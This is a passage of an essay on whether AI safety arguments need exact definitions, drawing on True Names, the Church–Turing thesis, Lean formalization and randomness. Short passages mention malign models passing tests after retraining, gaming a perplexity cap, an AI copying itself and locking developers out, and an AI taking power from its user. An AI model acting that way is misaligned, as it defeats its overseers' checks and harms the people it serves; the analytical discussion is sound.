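Wentworth disagrees with the many people who conclude from such examples that every definition fails under enough pressure. He gives a counterexample from electronic security. Engineers worry that a device will leak its internal signals by radio, so they design it so that the leaked and internal signals have exactly zero correlation. But correlation only measures how well a straight line describes the relation between two quantities, so a clever adversary can still recover information by using more complicated statistics.

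A leaked signal can reveal information about an internal signal even when the correlation between them is zero. Suppose the internal signal X is −1, 0 or 1, each with probability 1/3, and the leaked signal Y is X². The correlation is zero if the covariance E[XY] − E[X]E[Y] is zero, where E stands for the average. XY is X³, which is −1, 0 or 1 equally often, so E[XY] is 0. E[X] is also 0, so the covariance is 0 − 0 × 2/3 = 0. But an adversary who sees Y can tell whether X is 0, which raises the adversary's chance of guessing X correctly from 1/3 to 2/3.

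Mutual information measures how much learning one quantity reduces uncertainty about another, whatever form their relation takes. Here X determines Y completely, so the mutual information equals the whole uncertainty in Y, which is 0 with probability 1/3 and 1 with probability 2/3:

I(X;Y) = −(1/3) log₂(1/3) − (2/3) log₂(2/3) ≈ 0.92 bits

X itself contains log₂ 3 ≈ 1.58 bits, so the "uncorrelated" leak gives away more than half of it.

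If engineers make the mutual information zero instead, seeing Y does not change the probability of any value of X, so no calculation on Y can help the adversary, however much computing power or ingenuity goes into it. Wentworth calls a definition like this a True Name, a mathematical formulation that still works as intended under heavy optimization pressure. He wants True Names for human values, or failing that for something like "corrigibility" or "do what I mean". He also wants them for "optimizer" and "goal", so that researchers could inspect a trained system for goals they never intended to give it.

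Correlation is defined as exactly as mutual information, and mathematicians have proved theorems about both. Correlation failed because it did not match what the engineers meant by "no leak". Precision alone therefore can't make a safety argument hold.

A guarantee based on mutual information also covers only the signals that somebody thought to include. Suppose a secret bit is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and a device leaks two signals. The first is a fair coin flip. The second is the secret bit if the coin shows heads, and the opposite of the secret bit if it shows tails. Each signal on its own has zero mutual information with the secret, but anyone who sees both can work out the secret. An engineer who tested the signals separately would correctly measure zero for each and miss the leak. A True Name for "benign" could fail in the same way if it covered each AI separately and the danger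 came from several AIs acting together.

### How exact does a definition have to be?

Wentworth mentions a case that counts against the need for formal definitions. A one-time pad encrypts a message with a random key that is as long as the message and never reused, and its security was intuitively obvious long before anyone could prove it. If the first letter of the encrypted message is Q, then for every possible original letter, exactly one key letter would have turned it into Q, and all the key letters are equally likely, so a codebreaker learns nothing from the Q. This reasoning is informal, but it covers every possible codebreaker, including ones far more capable than the person who thought of it.

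The example supports Christiano's view that informal analysis can sometimes rule out a capable opponent. Wentworth answers that people have also got encryption wrong many times, often with disastrous results, because it is hard to see which parts of a method matter. The one-time pad also illustrates this difficulty, since the argument for its security depends on never using a key page twice, though reusing one might seem like a small shortcut. In the 1940s the Soviet Union issued some key pages twice, and American codebreakers used the duplicates to read some of its secret messages.

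Shah's view that errors about an AI's motivation do less damage than errors in a specified objective suggests another limit on Wentworth's argument. The factory manager in the nail story was trying to maximize the planners' definition, whereas "benign" in Christiano's proposals is a word people use when they reason about the AI, and nobody instructs the AI to maximize benignity. If the AI really is trying to help, it has no reason to look for gaps in the word. But this defense assumes that the safety argument has already succeeded, since an AI that is not trying to help may well look for gaps.

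Developers can also optimize against a definition themselves, by retraining until a model passes a test based on it. Suppose a training method always produces malign models, and a test for benign behavior catches 90% of them. If the test's misses are independent, developers who keep retraining have an 88% chance of getting a model that passes within 20 attempts (1 − 0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.88). That model is as malign as any that failed, and it can pass without having any information about the test.

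A commenter on Wentworth's essay objected to the choice between getting alignment by luck and finding True Names. The commenter argued that what alignment requires depends on how strongly AI systems tend to become incorrigible as they grow more capable, and how early that tendency begins, which is unknown. If the tendency is zero, alignment happens by default. If it is moderate, ordinary training and oversight will work if developers apply them carefully enough. Developers need definitions that survive unlimited optimization pressure only if the tendency is close to infinite.

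This is a better way to frame the question, because it turns a demand for rigor into a claim about AI that could be true or false. It also explains why the two sides find each other's standards odd. A researcher who expects weak optimization pressure will see the search for True Names as more work than an easy problem needs, while one who expects strong pressure will see careful informal reasoning as no better than carelessness. But the commenter's scale doesn't include a way to measure the pressure in advance, and measurements on today's systems may not carry over to more capable ones.

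People also disagree about whether True Names for alignment exist at all. In *Agent foundations* (2025), Alex Altair is "pretty sure" that there is a concept of corrigible agents that reflects a real division in nature, and hopes to find it by thinking and proving theorems, without experiments. Altair points out that people could have worked out the theory of computation before they had computers. One critic replied that computation might be a unique case in how well it formalized, and that people remember the elegant mathematics that turned out to be useful and forget the much larger amount that did not. Another participant answered that most experiments are forgotten too, and that information theory and several other foundational ideas came from theoretical work of this kind. The critic responded that experiments had separated the successful theories from the mistaken ones. Relying on experiments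 is awkward for safety, because people might be unable to repeat an experiment on a superintelligence.

### A precise conjecture that turned out to be false

Kosoy's fallback standard was a well-defined conjecture with a lot of evidence behind it. Computer scientists had one in the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi introduced in 1999. It concerns 3-SAT, a logic problem similar to that of a host choosing among n possible guests. The host has a list of conditions, such as "Ann comes, or Bob comes, or Carl stays home", each involving three people, and wants a guest list that satisfies all of them. Trying every list takes 2^n attempts. The hypothesis is that there is a fixed number c above zero such that every algorithm for the problem needs at least 2^(cn) steps. If c were 0.1, for example, this minimum would double with every ten extra guests.

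Researchers proved many results of the form "if the hypothesis is true, this other problem is hard too", knowing that the hypothesis might be false. In *The Moral Hazard of Avoiding Complexity Assumptions* (2016), on the blog Computational Complexity, Lance Fortnow wrote that nobody could be completely confident in assumptions like the strong version of this hypothesis, which makes a bolder claim about related problems. Fortnow added that computer scientists were unlikely to disprove these assumptions in the near future, so the assumptions were still evidence of extreme difficulty.

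In October 2026 OpenAI published a proof that the hypothesis is false. Fortnow's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) describes the result, an algorithm whose running time is roughly 2 to the power of n × (log log n)/√(log n). The fraction multiplying n shrinks towards zero as n grows, so it eventually falls below any fixed c. The proof came with a version for Lean, which checks proofs mechanically. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) presents a separate refutation that an internal Claude model discovered, also with a Lean version.

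The theorems that began "if the hypothesis is true" are still valid, but nobody can use them to conclude that a problem is hard. A safety argument that rested on a precise conjecture could fail in the same way if the conjecture turned out to be false, even if every step of its reasoning was valid.

The evidence for the hypothesis was largely that capable people had failed to find a faster algorithm, and an AI then found one. A well-supported conjecture about alignment could fail in the same way. If the support is that human researchers have not thought of a way around a safety measure, that is weak evidence about whether a more capable AI could find one. Making the conjecture precise does not solve this problem, although proving it would.

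Precision did help when the hypothesis turned out to be false. Everyone agreed on what would count as a refutation, so a machine could check one, and two researchers posted simpler proofs within days. Nobody can refute "amplification keeps an AI benign" as conclusively, because its defenders can always reply that the failed system was never benign in the intended sense.

The refutation also had little practical effect. Szeider calculates in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, using the paper's own parameters, that the new algorithm is just an exhaustive search on inputs with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses. That number has more than 39,000 digits, so this covers every input that fits in a computer's memory. Fortnow predicts in *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026) that no version of the algorithm will ever beat the method that existing programs use for such problems.

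The formal hypothesis was false, but this barely affected the informal belief that motivated much of the interest in it, that hard logic problems take an impractically long time to solve. In *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), Fortnow also separates the formal and informal versions of P versus NP. The informal question is whether there are efficient ways to solve problems such as finding 300 Facebook users who are all friends with one another, while the formal question has a mathematical definition. Answering the formal question would not necessarily settle the informal one.

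Szeider also checked whether the statement OpenAI had verified in Lean correctly expressed the intended result, and found that it did, though for a slightly weaker bound. Every machine-checked proof needs this check, because Lean can confirm that a proof establishes a formal statement, but a person has to decide whether the statement means what people take it to mean. The same would be true of a machine-checked proof that an AI is benign.

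### Perplexity as a limit on capability

Suppose AI companies agreed to limit their systems' capabilities and chose perplexity as the metric. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and lower is better. At each point in a passage, the model assigns a probability to the word that actually comes next. If these probabilities are p₁, p₂, …, p_N for N words, the perplexity is (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_N)^(−1/N). For example, if a model gives three successive words probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, the product is 1/64 and the perplexity is 4. The model is then as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely words.

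This definition is precise, but it does not directly measure how well a model carries out a long task or uses software tools, and a developer could game it. Suppose a model gives the correct next word a probability of 0.8 every time, for a perplexity of 1.25. Its developer adds a final step that lowers this probability to 0.3 and spreads the remaining probability over many other words, so that the correct word is still the most likely one. The perplexity rises to 3.33, which makes the model look much weaker. But if the model always chooses its most likely word, it will write the same text as before and be just as useful to someone who wants to misuse it. The other companies could repeat the measurement, and they would find the developer within the limit.

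## How a formal definition is matched to an informal notion: computability

Suppose a mathematician defines "benign" as an exact property B of programs and proves that a training method produces only programs with property B. The proof doesn't show that B is what people meant by "benign", so somebody still has to judge that. The mathematician could add "every program with property B is benign" as an axiom, but then somebody would have to judge whether the axiom is true, which is the same problem.

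Mathematicians run into this whenever they define a word that people already use. A curve was once called "continuous", roughly, if one could draw it without lifting the pen. Under the modern definition, a function is continuous if, at every point, one can keep the change in its output as small as one likes by keeping the change in its input small enough. This definition covers the curves people draw, but also some that nobody could draw because they are so jagged that they have no slope anywhere.

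Computability is probably the most successful case of matching a formal definition to an informal notion. In the 1930s logicians replaced the loose idea of a method that a person can follow mechanically with an exact definition, and almost everyone who has studied the question since has accepted it.

### What a replacement has to achieve

The philosopher Rudolf Carnap called this kind of replacement explication and gave four criteria for it. The new concept should be exact, and similar enough to the old one to be used in its place. It should also be fruitful, which for a mathematical concept mostly means leading to theorems. The fourth criterion is simplicity, which only decides between candidates that meet the other criteria equally well (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Supplement to Rudolf Carnap*). Carnap also wanted people to clarify the old concept informally before replacing it,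 for instance by giving examples of what they do and do not mean.

One of Carnap's examples was "fish", a word that used to cover whales. Zoologists adopted a narrower concept that leaves whales out. It was less similar to the old concept, but zoologists could now make many more general statements that were true of all fish.

P. F. Strawson objected that replacing an informal concept with a more exact one can change the subject. If someone wants to understand the human heart, in the sense of people's feelings, a physiology textbook won't help, however exact and fruitful its concepts are. Carnap's defenders can answer that people often want the better concept once they have it, as with the zoological concept of fish.

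That answer is weaker when the concept is part of a safety argument. Zoologists harmed nobody when they stopped classifying whales as fish. But if a theorist adopts a definition of "benign" that includes a few harmful systems because it makes the theory neater, people are still in danger despite the theorem. Excluding some harmless systems is a much less serious mistake, because it only makes developers reject AIs they could have used. So a definition in a safety argument can give up some similarity to the informal concept by being narrower, but not by being broader.

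### Kreisel's squeezing argument

The logician Georg Kreisel found a case where people can judge how similar a formal definition is to an informal notion by a better method than comparing examples. *On the methodology of informal rigour* (2021) traces the argument to Kreisel's 1967 paper "Informal rigour and completeness proofs".

*Squeezing arguments* (Smith 2010) sets out the general pattern. The argument starts with an informal concept and two exact conditions, one that is obviously enough for the concept to apply and one that the concept obviously requires. For "tall", as applied to men, these could be "over seven feet" and "over five feet", since every man over seven feet is tall and every tall man is over five feet. This pair isn't much use, because most men are between the two heights. But if someone could prove that everything meeting the weaker condition also meets the stronger one,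 nothing would be in between, and the informal concept would cover exactly the same things as both conditions.

Kreisel applied this to logical validity. The argument "Everyone admires someone, so there is someone whom everyone admires" has a bad form. If "everyone" and "someone" range over the whole numbers and "admires" means "is smaller than", the premise is true, because every number is smaller than some number, but the conclusion is false, because no number is larger than every number. An argument is valid in virtue of its form if no reinterpretation like this makes its premises true and its conclusion false.

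That explanation doesn't specify which reinterpretations count. The textbook definition, which goes back to Alfred Tarski, considers only models, which are interpretations whose objects form a set. But some collections, such as the collection of all sets, are too big to be sets. An argument might therefore have no counterexample in any model but have one in an interpretation whose objects form such a collection, and the textbook definition would wrongly count it as valid.

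Kreisel's argument rules this out for first-order logic, the logic of words such as "and", "not", "all" and "some":

1. If a conclusion is derivable from its premises by the standard rules, the argument is valid. Each rule plainly preserves truth under any interpretation, however large, so a chain of such steps does too.
2. If an argument is valid, it holds in every model, because models are among the interpretations that validity covers.
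3. If an argument holds in every model, its conclusion is derivable. This is the completeness theorem, which Kurt Gödel proved in 1929.

The three steps form a circle, so the derivable arguments, the valid arguments and the arguments that hold in every model are the same. An argument that fails in some enormous collection is not valid. By step 1 it is therefore not derivable, so by step 3 it also fails in some ordinary model.

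Only step 3 is a theorem, as Timothy Chow pointed out in a 2016 mailing-list exchange that *Counterfactuals in relative computability theory* quotes. The first two steps connect an informal concept to exact ones, and somebody has to accept them without a proof in the formal system. But they are much easier to judge than the claim Kreisel started with. A logician can check that each rule in a short list preserves truth, but cannot survey every argument and every collection.

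The squeeze also works only on a concept that people have already partly sharpened. Smith asks whether "The cup contains some water, so it contains some H₂O molecules" is valid. The premise can't be true without the conclusion, but the form of the sentences doesn't guarantee that, and people have intuitions for both answers. Smith therefore separates an initial jumble of ideas about validity, a partly sharpened notion that is still informal, and the exact definitions. Kreisel's argument connects the last two. It cannot show that everybody had meant the partly sharpened notion all along, and Smith criticizes the philosopher Hartry Field for reading it as if it could.

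Nobody has a similar argument for "benign". Stopping immediately and doing nothing is sufficient for a program to be benign, and not poisoning its users is necessary. But every AI that anyone would want to build falls between those two conditions, so they don't determine which of these AIs are benign. People also haven't agreed on a partly sharpened notion of "benign" that a squeezing argument could use.

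### How logicians came to accept a definition of computability

In 1928 David Hilbert and Wilhelm Ackermann described what they considered the main problem of mathematical logic, which was to find a method for deciding whether any given formula of first-order logic is provable. Logicians call a method effective if it consists of finitely many exact instructions that a person could carry out with paper and pencil, in finitely many steps and without insight. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Church-Turing Thesis* (1997) notes that this description is informal, since it leaves "insight" unexplained.

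Alonzo Church proposed an exact definition of the functions that people can calculate effectively. He identified them with the recursive functions, whose defining equations fix each value in terms of earlier ones. For addition, the equations are x + 0 = x and x + (y + 1) = (x + y) + 1. Church's second definition, lambda-definability, was based on repeatedly substituting expressions into one another, and he and Stephen Kleene proved that both definitions cover the same functions. Church wrote in a 1935 letter that Gödel regarded the proposal to use lambda-definability as "thoroughly unsatisfactory". Emil Post complained that by calling the identification a definition, Church had disguised a hypothesis that needed continual verification.

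They had reason to be careful, because an earlier candidate had failed. Dershowitz and Gurevich (2008), in *A Natural Axiomatization of Computability and Proof of Church's Thesis*, recall that for some time people thought the primitive recursive functions, which Thoralf Skolem introduced in 1923, were the only computable ones. In modern terms, these are the functions a program can compute if it fixes the number of repetitions of every loop before starting it. In 1928 Ackermann described a function that a person could compute but that grows too fast for any such program to compute.

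There is also a general argument that the class of primitive recursive functions is too small. Each one has a finite recipe, so the recipes can all be listed. Let g(n) be one more than the result of applying the nth recipe to the number n. A person can compute g(n) by looking up the nth recipe, following it for n and adding 1. But g differs from the first function at 1, from the second at 2, and so on, so it is not primitive recursive. Smith cites this kind of argument as a real mathematical proof about an informal concept. The proof needs no definition of "computable", because anyone can see that the instructions for g are a method for computing it.

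Unlike Church, Alan Turing asked what a person does when calculating. In 1936 this was a common job, and the people who did it were called computers. The person writes symbols on paper, which we can imagine is divided into squares. They can tell apart only finitely many symbols, because with infinitely many, some would look almost identical. They can take in only a limited number of squares at once and shift their attention only a limited distance at a time. Their next step depends only on what they see and their state of mind, and they need only finitely many states of mind.

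A Turing machine works under the same limits. It has a tape divided into squares, a finite number of internal states, and a table that specifies what it does for each combination of state and symbol. To add 1 to a binary number, for example, it starts at the rightmost digit. As long as it reads a 1, it writes 0 and moves left. When it reads a 0 or a blank, it writes 1 and stops. This turns 1011 (eleven) into 1100 (twelve).

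Turing then argued that a machine of this kind can do anything the person can. If the person takes in five squares at a glance, the machine reads them one at a time and uses its internal state to keep track of what it has read. In case "state of mind" seemed too mysterious, Turing also imagined a person who takes a break after every step and leaves a written note about how to continue. The notes and the paper then determine the whole calculation, so the argument no longer depends on the idea of a state of mind.

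This convinced Gödel, who later said that Turing had established the correct definition beyond any doubt. Turing also proved that his machines compute exactly the functions that Church had picked out, and every later attempt to define effective calculation has produced the same class. Definitions of randomness never converged in this way. The argument that ruled out the primitive recursive functions also fails against Turing's definition, because some Turing machines never stop. When the nth machine runs forever on the number n, there is no result to add 1 to, and no machine can reliably find such cases and skip them.

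People often cite the agreement between definitions as the main evidence for the Church–Turing thesis, the claim that a Turing machine can carry out every effective method. Kreisel asked "what excludes the case of a systematic error?" Equivalent definitions are either all right or all wrong, and people with the same training might all overlook the same kind of method. Turing's analysis is better evidence because it starts from the limits of the person doing the calculating, which gives a reason to think there are no further methods to overlook. If several teams independently arrived at the same definition of "benign", their agreement would be some evidence for it, but they would still need an argument like Turing's.

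### Axioms for computation

Turing's analysis has weak points too. Gödel himself later objected that the mind is "constantly developing", so the number of states it can be in might grow without limit. Dershowitz and Gurevich ask how anyone can be certain that a string of symbols can represent every elaborate data structure. They set out to replace the analysis with a few general postulates about algorithms, which say, roughly:

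1. An algorithm moves from one state to the next in separate steps, and each state determines the next.
2. Each state is a mathematical structure, meaning a collection of objects with operations on them, and it makes no difference what the individual objects are.
3. A fixed, finite description governs every step, so no step involves searching through an unlimited part of the state.
4. At the start, the algorithm has only operations that are undeniably computable, such as basic arithmetic.

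From these they proved that if an algorithm computes a function on the whole numbers, that function is recursive. In their account, an algorithm's states can be lists, graphs or anything else that mathematicians describe, so they don't have to assume that everything fits on a tape.

They call the result a proof of Church's thesis. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that their theorem doesn't mention effective calculability, which is what Church's thesis is about. The theorem establishes the thesis only if the postulates correctly describe effective calculation, which is itself an unproved thesis of much the same kind.

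The objection is right, but the postulates are still an improvement because they divide a large doubt into smaller ones. The first postulate, for example, excludes continuous processes, random choices and algorithms that wait for input from outside. Anyone who thinks these should count as computation can identify the first postulate as the part of the proof they reject, which is more specific than a feeling that "recursive" is too narrow.

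Turing never thought his thesis could be proved. He described a closely related claim as "something between a theorem and a definition" and said that propaganda suited it better than proof. Smith, in *Squeezing Church's Thesis Again* (2010), argues that an informal proof is possible, but admits that few people agree.

### Was there a single notion to capture?

Gödel thought that the exact concept of a mechanical procedure had existed all along, and that Turing helped people see it clearly. Shapiro (2006), in *Computability, Proof, and Open-Texture*, holds that the notion of computability was partly open before 1936. "Open texture" is Friedrich Waismann's term for the way a word's established use fails to settle every possible case. On Shapiro's view, the work of the 1930s helped to fix the notion as well as describe it.

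An imaginary device called an accelerating Turing machine shows what the informal notion of computability left open. It takes one minute for its first step and half as long for each step as for the one before. Since 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … never exceeds 2, it completes infinitely many steps in two minutes. It can therefore determine, for any ordinary program, whether that program ever stops. It writes 0 on its tape and simulates the program, changing the 0 to a 1 if the program stops. After two minutes, the tape holds the answer. No ordinary Turing machine can do this for every program.

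Turing's analysis excludes the device, because no person works like that, so the device doesn't make the question of whether a program stops "computable" in his sense. But Smith doubts that the everyday idea of what "can be computed" settles whether people or machines do the computing, or whether the laws of physics have to allow it. Shagrir, in *Effective computation by human and machine*, argues that if Turing and Church were describing human calculation, as most scholars now think, then the notion has changed since 1936.

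Altair's hope of discovering a concept of corrigibility that reflects a real division in nature is close to Gödel's view of computability. Computability is the most favorable case anyone has, so if Shapiro is right that its formal definition was partly a decision, a formal definition of "benign" will probably be partly a decision too. The decision about computability did little harm, because nobody can build an accelerating machine. The open cases for "benign" are more practical. One is an AI that takes power away from its user for the sake of the user's long-term values, which Christiano counted as aligned but not corrigible. A theorist who settles that case by definition is deciding how a real AI may treat people.

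### Showing a method and excluding every method

In 1900 Hilbert asked for a process that would determine whether any polynomial equation has a solution in whole numbers, as x² + y² = z² does (3² + 4² = 5²). If somebody had found such a process the next year, other mathematicians could have tried it, followed the argument that it always works, and agreed that it was a process. They would not have needed a definition of "process". People had used Euclid's method for finding the greatest common divisor of two numbers for more than 2,000 years without such a definition.

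No process can determine, for every polynomial equation with integer coefficients, whether it has an integer solution. Yuri Matiyasevich completed the proof of this in 1970, building on work by Martin Davis, Hilary Putnam and Julia Robinson. The proof had to rule out every possible method, including those nobody had thought of, and familiarity with examples is not enough to do that. Turing compared "systematic method" to "vegetable", a word people understand well enough until somebody asks whether it covers rhubarb or coal. He wrote that ordinary acquaintance with the phrase is not enough to prove that no method exists, because one must be able to say of any proposed method whether it is allowable.

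The simplest proof of this kind shows that no Turing machine can determine, for every program and every input, whether the program eventually stops. Suppose a Turing machine H could. Then one could build a program D that takes the text of any program and uses H to find out whether that program stops when given its own text. If it does, D runs forever, and otherwise D stops. When given its own text, D would therefore stop exactly when it runs forever. This is a contradiction, so H cannot exist.

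Strictly, this is a theorem about Turing machines. To conclude that no person could have a mechanical method either, we also need the claim that a Turing machine can carry out every such method. The converse, that every Turing machine is a mechanical method, is obvious, but the conclusion does not depend on it. A definition of "method" that was too broad would still support the conclusion, because the impossibility would hold for the real methods it included. A definition that was too narrow, such as the primitive recursive functions, would not.

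The claim "this AI will never act against us" has the same structure as "no method exists". People can recognize a clear case of an AI acting against them, such as copying itself to a stranger's server and locking its developers out, so an informal notion is good enough for showing that an AI is dangerous. It is much less adequate for showing that an AI is safe, because that requires ruling out ways of acting against people that nobody has imagined.

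The comparison also suggests that an imperfect definition may be enough for safety. One could define an exact class of actions that includes every harmful one, even if it also includes many harmless ones, and prove that the AI never does anything in the class. A program whose only output is a legal chess move, with no other way to affect the world, comes close to meeting this standard. So does Kosoy's fully encrypted AI. But a class broad enough to include every harmful action also includes most of what people want an AI to do, such as sending emails, writing software and giving advice.

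Turing could draw a useful boundary around what is computable because calculation breaks down into a few kinds of simple step, but harm doesn't seem to break down this way. An accurate email about train times is usually harmless, but not if it tells a stalker where to wait. To classify actions by their consequences instead, a theorist would need an exact account of the consequences and of how the AI's actions lead to them, which is much more work than describing how a clerk calculates with a pencil.

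In another way the safety claim is easier, because it can concern a single AI, whereas Matiyasevich had to rule out every method. The theorem about H implies that no general test can determine, for every program, whether it will ever perform some exactly specified action. (Such a test could also determine whether a program stops, if the program were first changed to perform the action when it would otherwise stop and at no other time.) But a proof about one particular program may still be possible.

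People also don't usually need certainty that something will never cause harm. They board airplanes that have a small chance of crashing. A claim that an AI is very unlikely to cause serious harm in a particular job doesn't require a definition that covers every conceivable situation, provided that people can recognize the harms that might come up in that job. How much the definition can leave out depends on whether the AI is looking for the situations it doesn't cover.

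### Machine-checked proofs of the wrong statement

If Lean accepts a proof, nobody needs to trust the person or AI that wrote it, but somebody still has to check the formal statement, as Szeider did for OpenAI's refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis. Small details can change what a statement means. For example, subtraction on the natural numbers in Lean never goes below zero, so 0 − 1 equals 0. The statement that n − 1 is less than n is therefore false when n is 0, although it is true for all integers under the usual subtraction.

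*Formal Conjectures* (2026) describes a collection of 7,559 mathematical statements in Lean, including 1,642 open conjectures, which Google DeepMind released for people and AI systems to work on. Its contributors had fixed 291 statements that failed to express the intended mathematics. They sort such errors by source. The translator may get a clear text wrong, the text may omit a detail that a human reader would fill in, such as the exclusion of a trivial case, or the text may not say what its author intended. The team also audited a fixed set of 100 statements and found 14 unfaithful. Seven were slightly different problems that were at least as hard, four were impossible to prove as written, and three were weaker than the intended claim. The weaker statements are the most misleading, because an AI can prove one and appear to have done more than it has.

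People had reviewed these statements. Errors can be far more common when an AI also translates the problems. In *From 67% to 97%*, igorrivin (2026) reports giving 823 textbook problems to Aristotle, an AI prover built by Harmonic. Aristotle produced a complete, verified proof for 97.6% of them, but only 67.3% of its formal statements matched the problems.

A well-known case involves Aristotle and a question by the mathematician Paul Erdős, number 124 on a website that collects his problems. Take all the powers of 3, of 4 and of 7:

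- 1, 3, 9, 27, …
- 1, 4, 16, 64, …
- 1, 7, 49, 343, …

Erdős considered any set of bases, each at least 3, for which the fractions 1/(d − 1) add up to at least 1, where d stands for each base in turn. He asked whether every sufficiently large whole number can be made by adding up entries, using each entry at most once. For the bases 3, 4 and 7, the fractions are 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6, which add up to exactly 1.

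In late November 2025, Boris Alexeev gave the Lean version to Aristotle, which proved that the answer is yes. In *Erdos 124 AI Solution* (2025), an online discussion that Anh Nguyễn started, the mathematician Kevin Buzzard wrote that the first step was to confirm that the statement was correct. Thomas Bloom, who runs the website, then explained that Erdős had asked two versions of the question and that Aristotle had solved the easier one.

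The easier version, which allows the 1 at the start of each list, has a short proof. The three 1s make every number up to 3. Adding the entry 3 extends this to 6, adding 4 extends it to 10, and adding 7 extends it to 17. The condition on the fractions guarantees that the next entry is never more than one above the largest number reached so far, so no gap appears. The harder version, from a 1996 paper that Erdős wrote with three colleagues, concerns sums that leave out the 1s and possibly other small powers. Without the 1s, no sum equals 1 or 2, so the short proof fails at its first step.

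The Lean statement also contained an extra assumption that its translators had not intended, though *Formal Conjectures* notes that Aristotle's proof did not use it. The more important mismatch may have been between what Erdős wrote and what he meant. Bloom thought Erdős might have had the harder version in mind and miswritten it in the two 1997 collections where the easier one appears, but called this pure speculation. The proof correctly answered the question Erdős published, but he died in 1996, so nobody can ask him whether it was the question he meant.

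Mathematicians have ways to catch such mismatches. One is to test a definition on cases where everyone knows the answer. If somebody defines a prime as a number with no divisors except 1 and itself, a test that 1 is not prime will fail and expose the mistake. The DeepMind collection contains 2,144 test statements, many of them for this purpose. Another way is to run AI provers on the statements regularly. When the team checked the resulting proofs and disproofs, they mostly found errors in the statements. A surprisingly easy proof that an AI is benign would likewise be a good reason to recheck the definition.

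Writing the statement before anyone has a proof also helps. OpenAI's Lean proof about the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow used a statement that was already in the collection, with changes only to notation and similar details, so nobody could have adjusted the statement to fit the proof. Developers could likewise fix a definition of "benign" before they knew which systems would satisfy it. But they would have no official description to compare it with, whereas the people who wrote the Navier–Stokes statement had one by the mathematician Charles Fefferman.

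## Randomness: several definitions for one word

Logicians agreed on one definition of computability, but mathematicians produced several conflicting definitions of a random sequence. They wanted to explain why almost everyone would suspect a supposedly fair coin that landed heads 100 times in a row. Yet a fair coin produces that sequence with the same probability as any other sequence of 100 flips, 2^(−100). *Algorithmic information theory and martingales* (Bienvenu and Shen, 2009) points out that classical probability theory doesn't address why some of these sequences look suspicious and others don't.

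Most of the definitions concern infinite sequences, because no sharp line separates random from non-random sequences of a fixed finite length. Below, 1 stands for heads and 0 for tails.

### Von Mises and selection rules

In 1919 the applied mathematician Richard von Mises proposed to base probability theory on random sequences, which he called collectives. For a fair coin, a collective has to meet two conditions:

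1. The proportion of heads among the first N flips approaches 1/2 as N grows.
2. The proportion also approaches 1/2 in any infinite subsequence that a selection rule picks out. A selection rule decides whether to include a flip by looking only at the flips before it.

The sequence 010101… meets the first condition, since half of its flips are heads. But the rule "take every second flip" picks out 1111…, where the proportion is 1, so the sequence fails the second condition.

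A selection rule is a simple gambling system in which the gambler bets on some flips and sits out the rest. People had long tried such systems in casinos without success. According to *Randomness* (2001), von Mises defended making this failure a principle of probability theory by comparing it to physicists' adoption of the principle of energy. He derived the usual rules for adding and multiplying probabilities from collectives, according to *The origins and legacy of Kolmogorov's Grundbegriffe* (2018).

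Von Mises described the allowed rules only informally. For any sequence, there is a list of the positions where it has heads. "Select the positions on this list" is a selection rule, because it doesn't use the result of the flip it is selecting, and it selects only heads (1111…). If every such rule is allowed, no sequence is random.

Abraham Wald showed in the 1930s that many sequences meet both conditions if one fixes a countable collection of rules, meaning rules that one can number 1, 2, 3 and so on. In 1940 Alonzo Church used the new definition of computability to choose the rules that a computer program could follow. There are only countably many programs, so Wald's result guarantees that random sequences exist.

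### Ville's counterexample

In 1939 Jean Ville had already proved a result that counts against any such choice. For every countable collection of rules, some sequence meets both of von Mises's conditions even though heads never outnumber tails at any point in it. The proportion of heads therefore approaches 1/2 without ever rising above it.

The construction is easiest to follow with a single rule, such as "select each flip that comes right after a head". We write the sequence one flip at a time, with 1 for heads and 0 for tails, so that the flips the rule selects and the flips it skips each run 0, 1, 0, 1 and so on. This gives 01 0011 0011 0011…. Half of the selected flips are heads, so the rule does not change the frequency of heads. Neither group ever contains more heads than tails, so the whole sequence doesn't either. This sequence is still obviously regular, and the rule "take every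 fourth flip" would select only tails. But we can add that rule too, and then every other rule in the collection, by splitting the flips into more and more groups, and heads will still never outnumber tails.

For a fair coin, however, the probability that heads never outnumber tails is about 8% over 100 flips and 0.8% over 10,000, and it falls towards zero as the number of flips grows.

A gambler who varied the stakes could also get rich from Ville's sequence. Ville considered gamblers who start with a fixed sum, never borrow, and stake any part of their money on the next flip at even odds. He called such a strategy a martingale, and Bienvenu and Shen give one that works on his sequence. Suppose first that the lead of tails over heads grows without limit. A gambler who starts with $1 and always bets $1 on tails has $1 plus the current lead, so the money grows without limit too.

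Otherwise some lead d keeps coming back, and after some time T the lead never drops below d. Whenever the lead equals d after time T, the next flip must be tails, so the gambler can safely bet everything. The gambler doesn't know d or T, but can divide the original dollar among all possible pairs of d and T, and one of the shares will grow without limit.

Mathematicians accepted Ville's theorem but disagreed about whether it refuted von Mises's definition. William Feller, reviewing one of Ville's early papers, could not see why anyone would want to replace selection rules with martingales. One defense of von Mises is that he needed to describe only the properties that give probability its meaning, not everything about a random sequence. Zaffora Blando (2015), in *From von Mises’ Impossibility of a Gambling System to Probabilistic Martingales*, concludes that the usual objections to his definition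 convince only people who already reject his view that probabilities are frequencies.

### Martin-Löf's tests

Per Martin-Löf, a Swedish mathematician who had studied with Andrei Kolmogorov in Moscow, published a new definition in 1966. He started from the idea that a random sequence has no property that a fair coin would produce with probability zero. Taken literally, this rules out every sequence, because "being exactly this sequence" is such a property. His solution, which resembled Church's, was to consider only the properties that a program can test for.

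A Martin-Löf test consists of sets U₁, U₂, U₃, … of infinite sequences of coin flips. For each n, a program lists finite strings of flips, and Uₙ contains every sequence that begins with one of those strings. The probability that a fair coin produces a sequence in Uₙ must be at most 2^(−n). A sequence fails the test if it belongs to every Uₙ, and it is Martin-Löf random if it passes every test.

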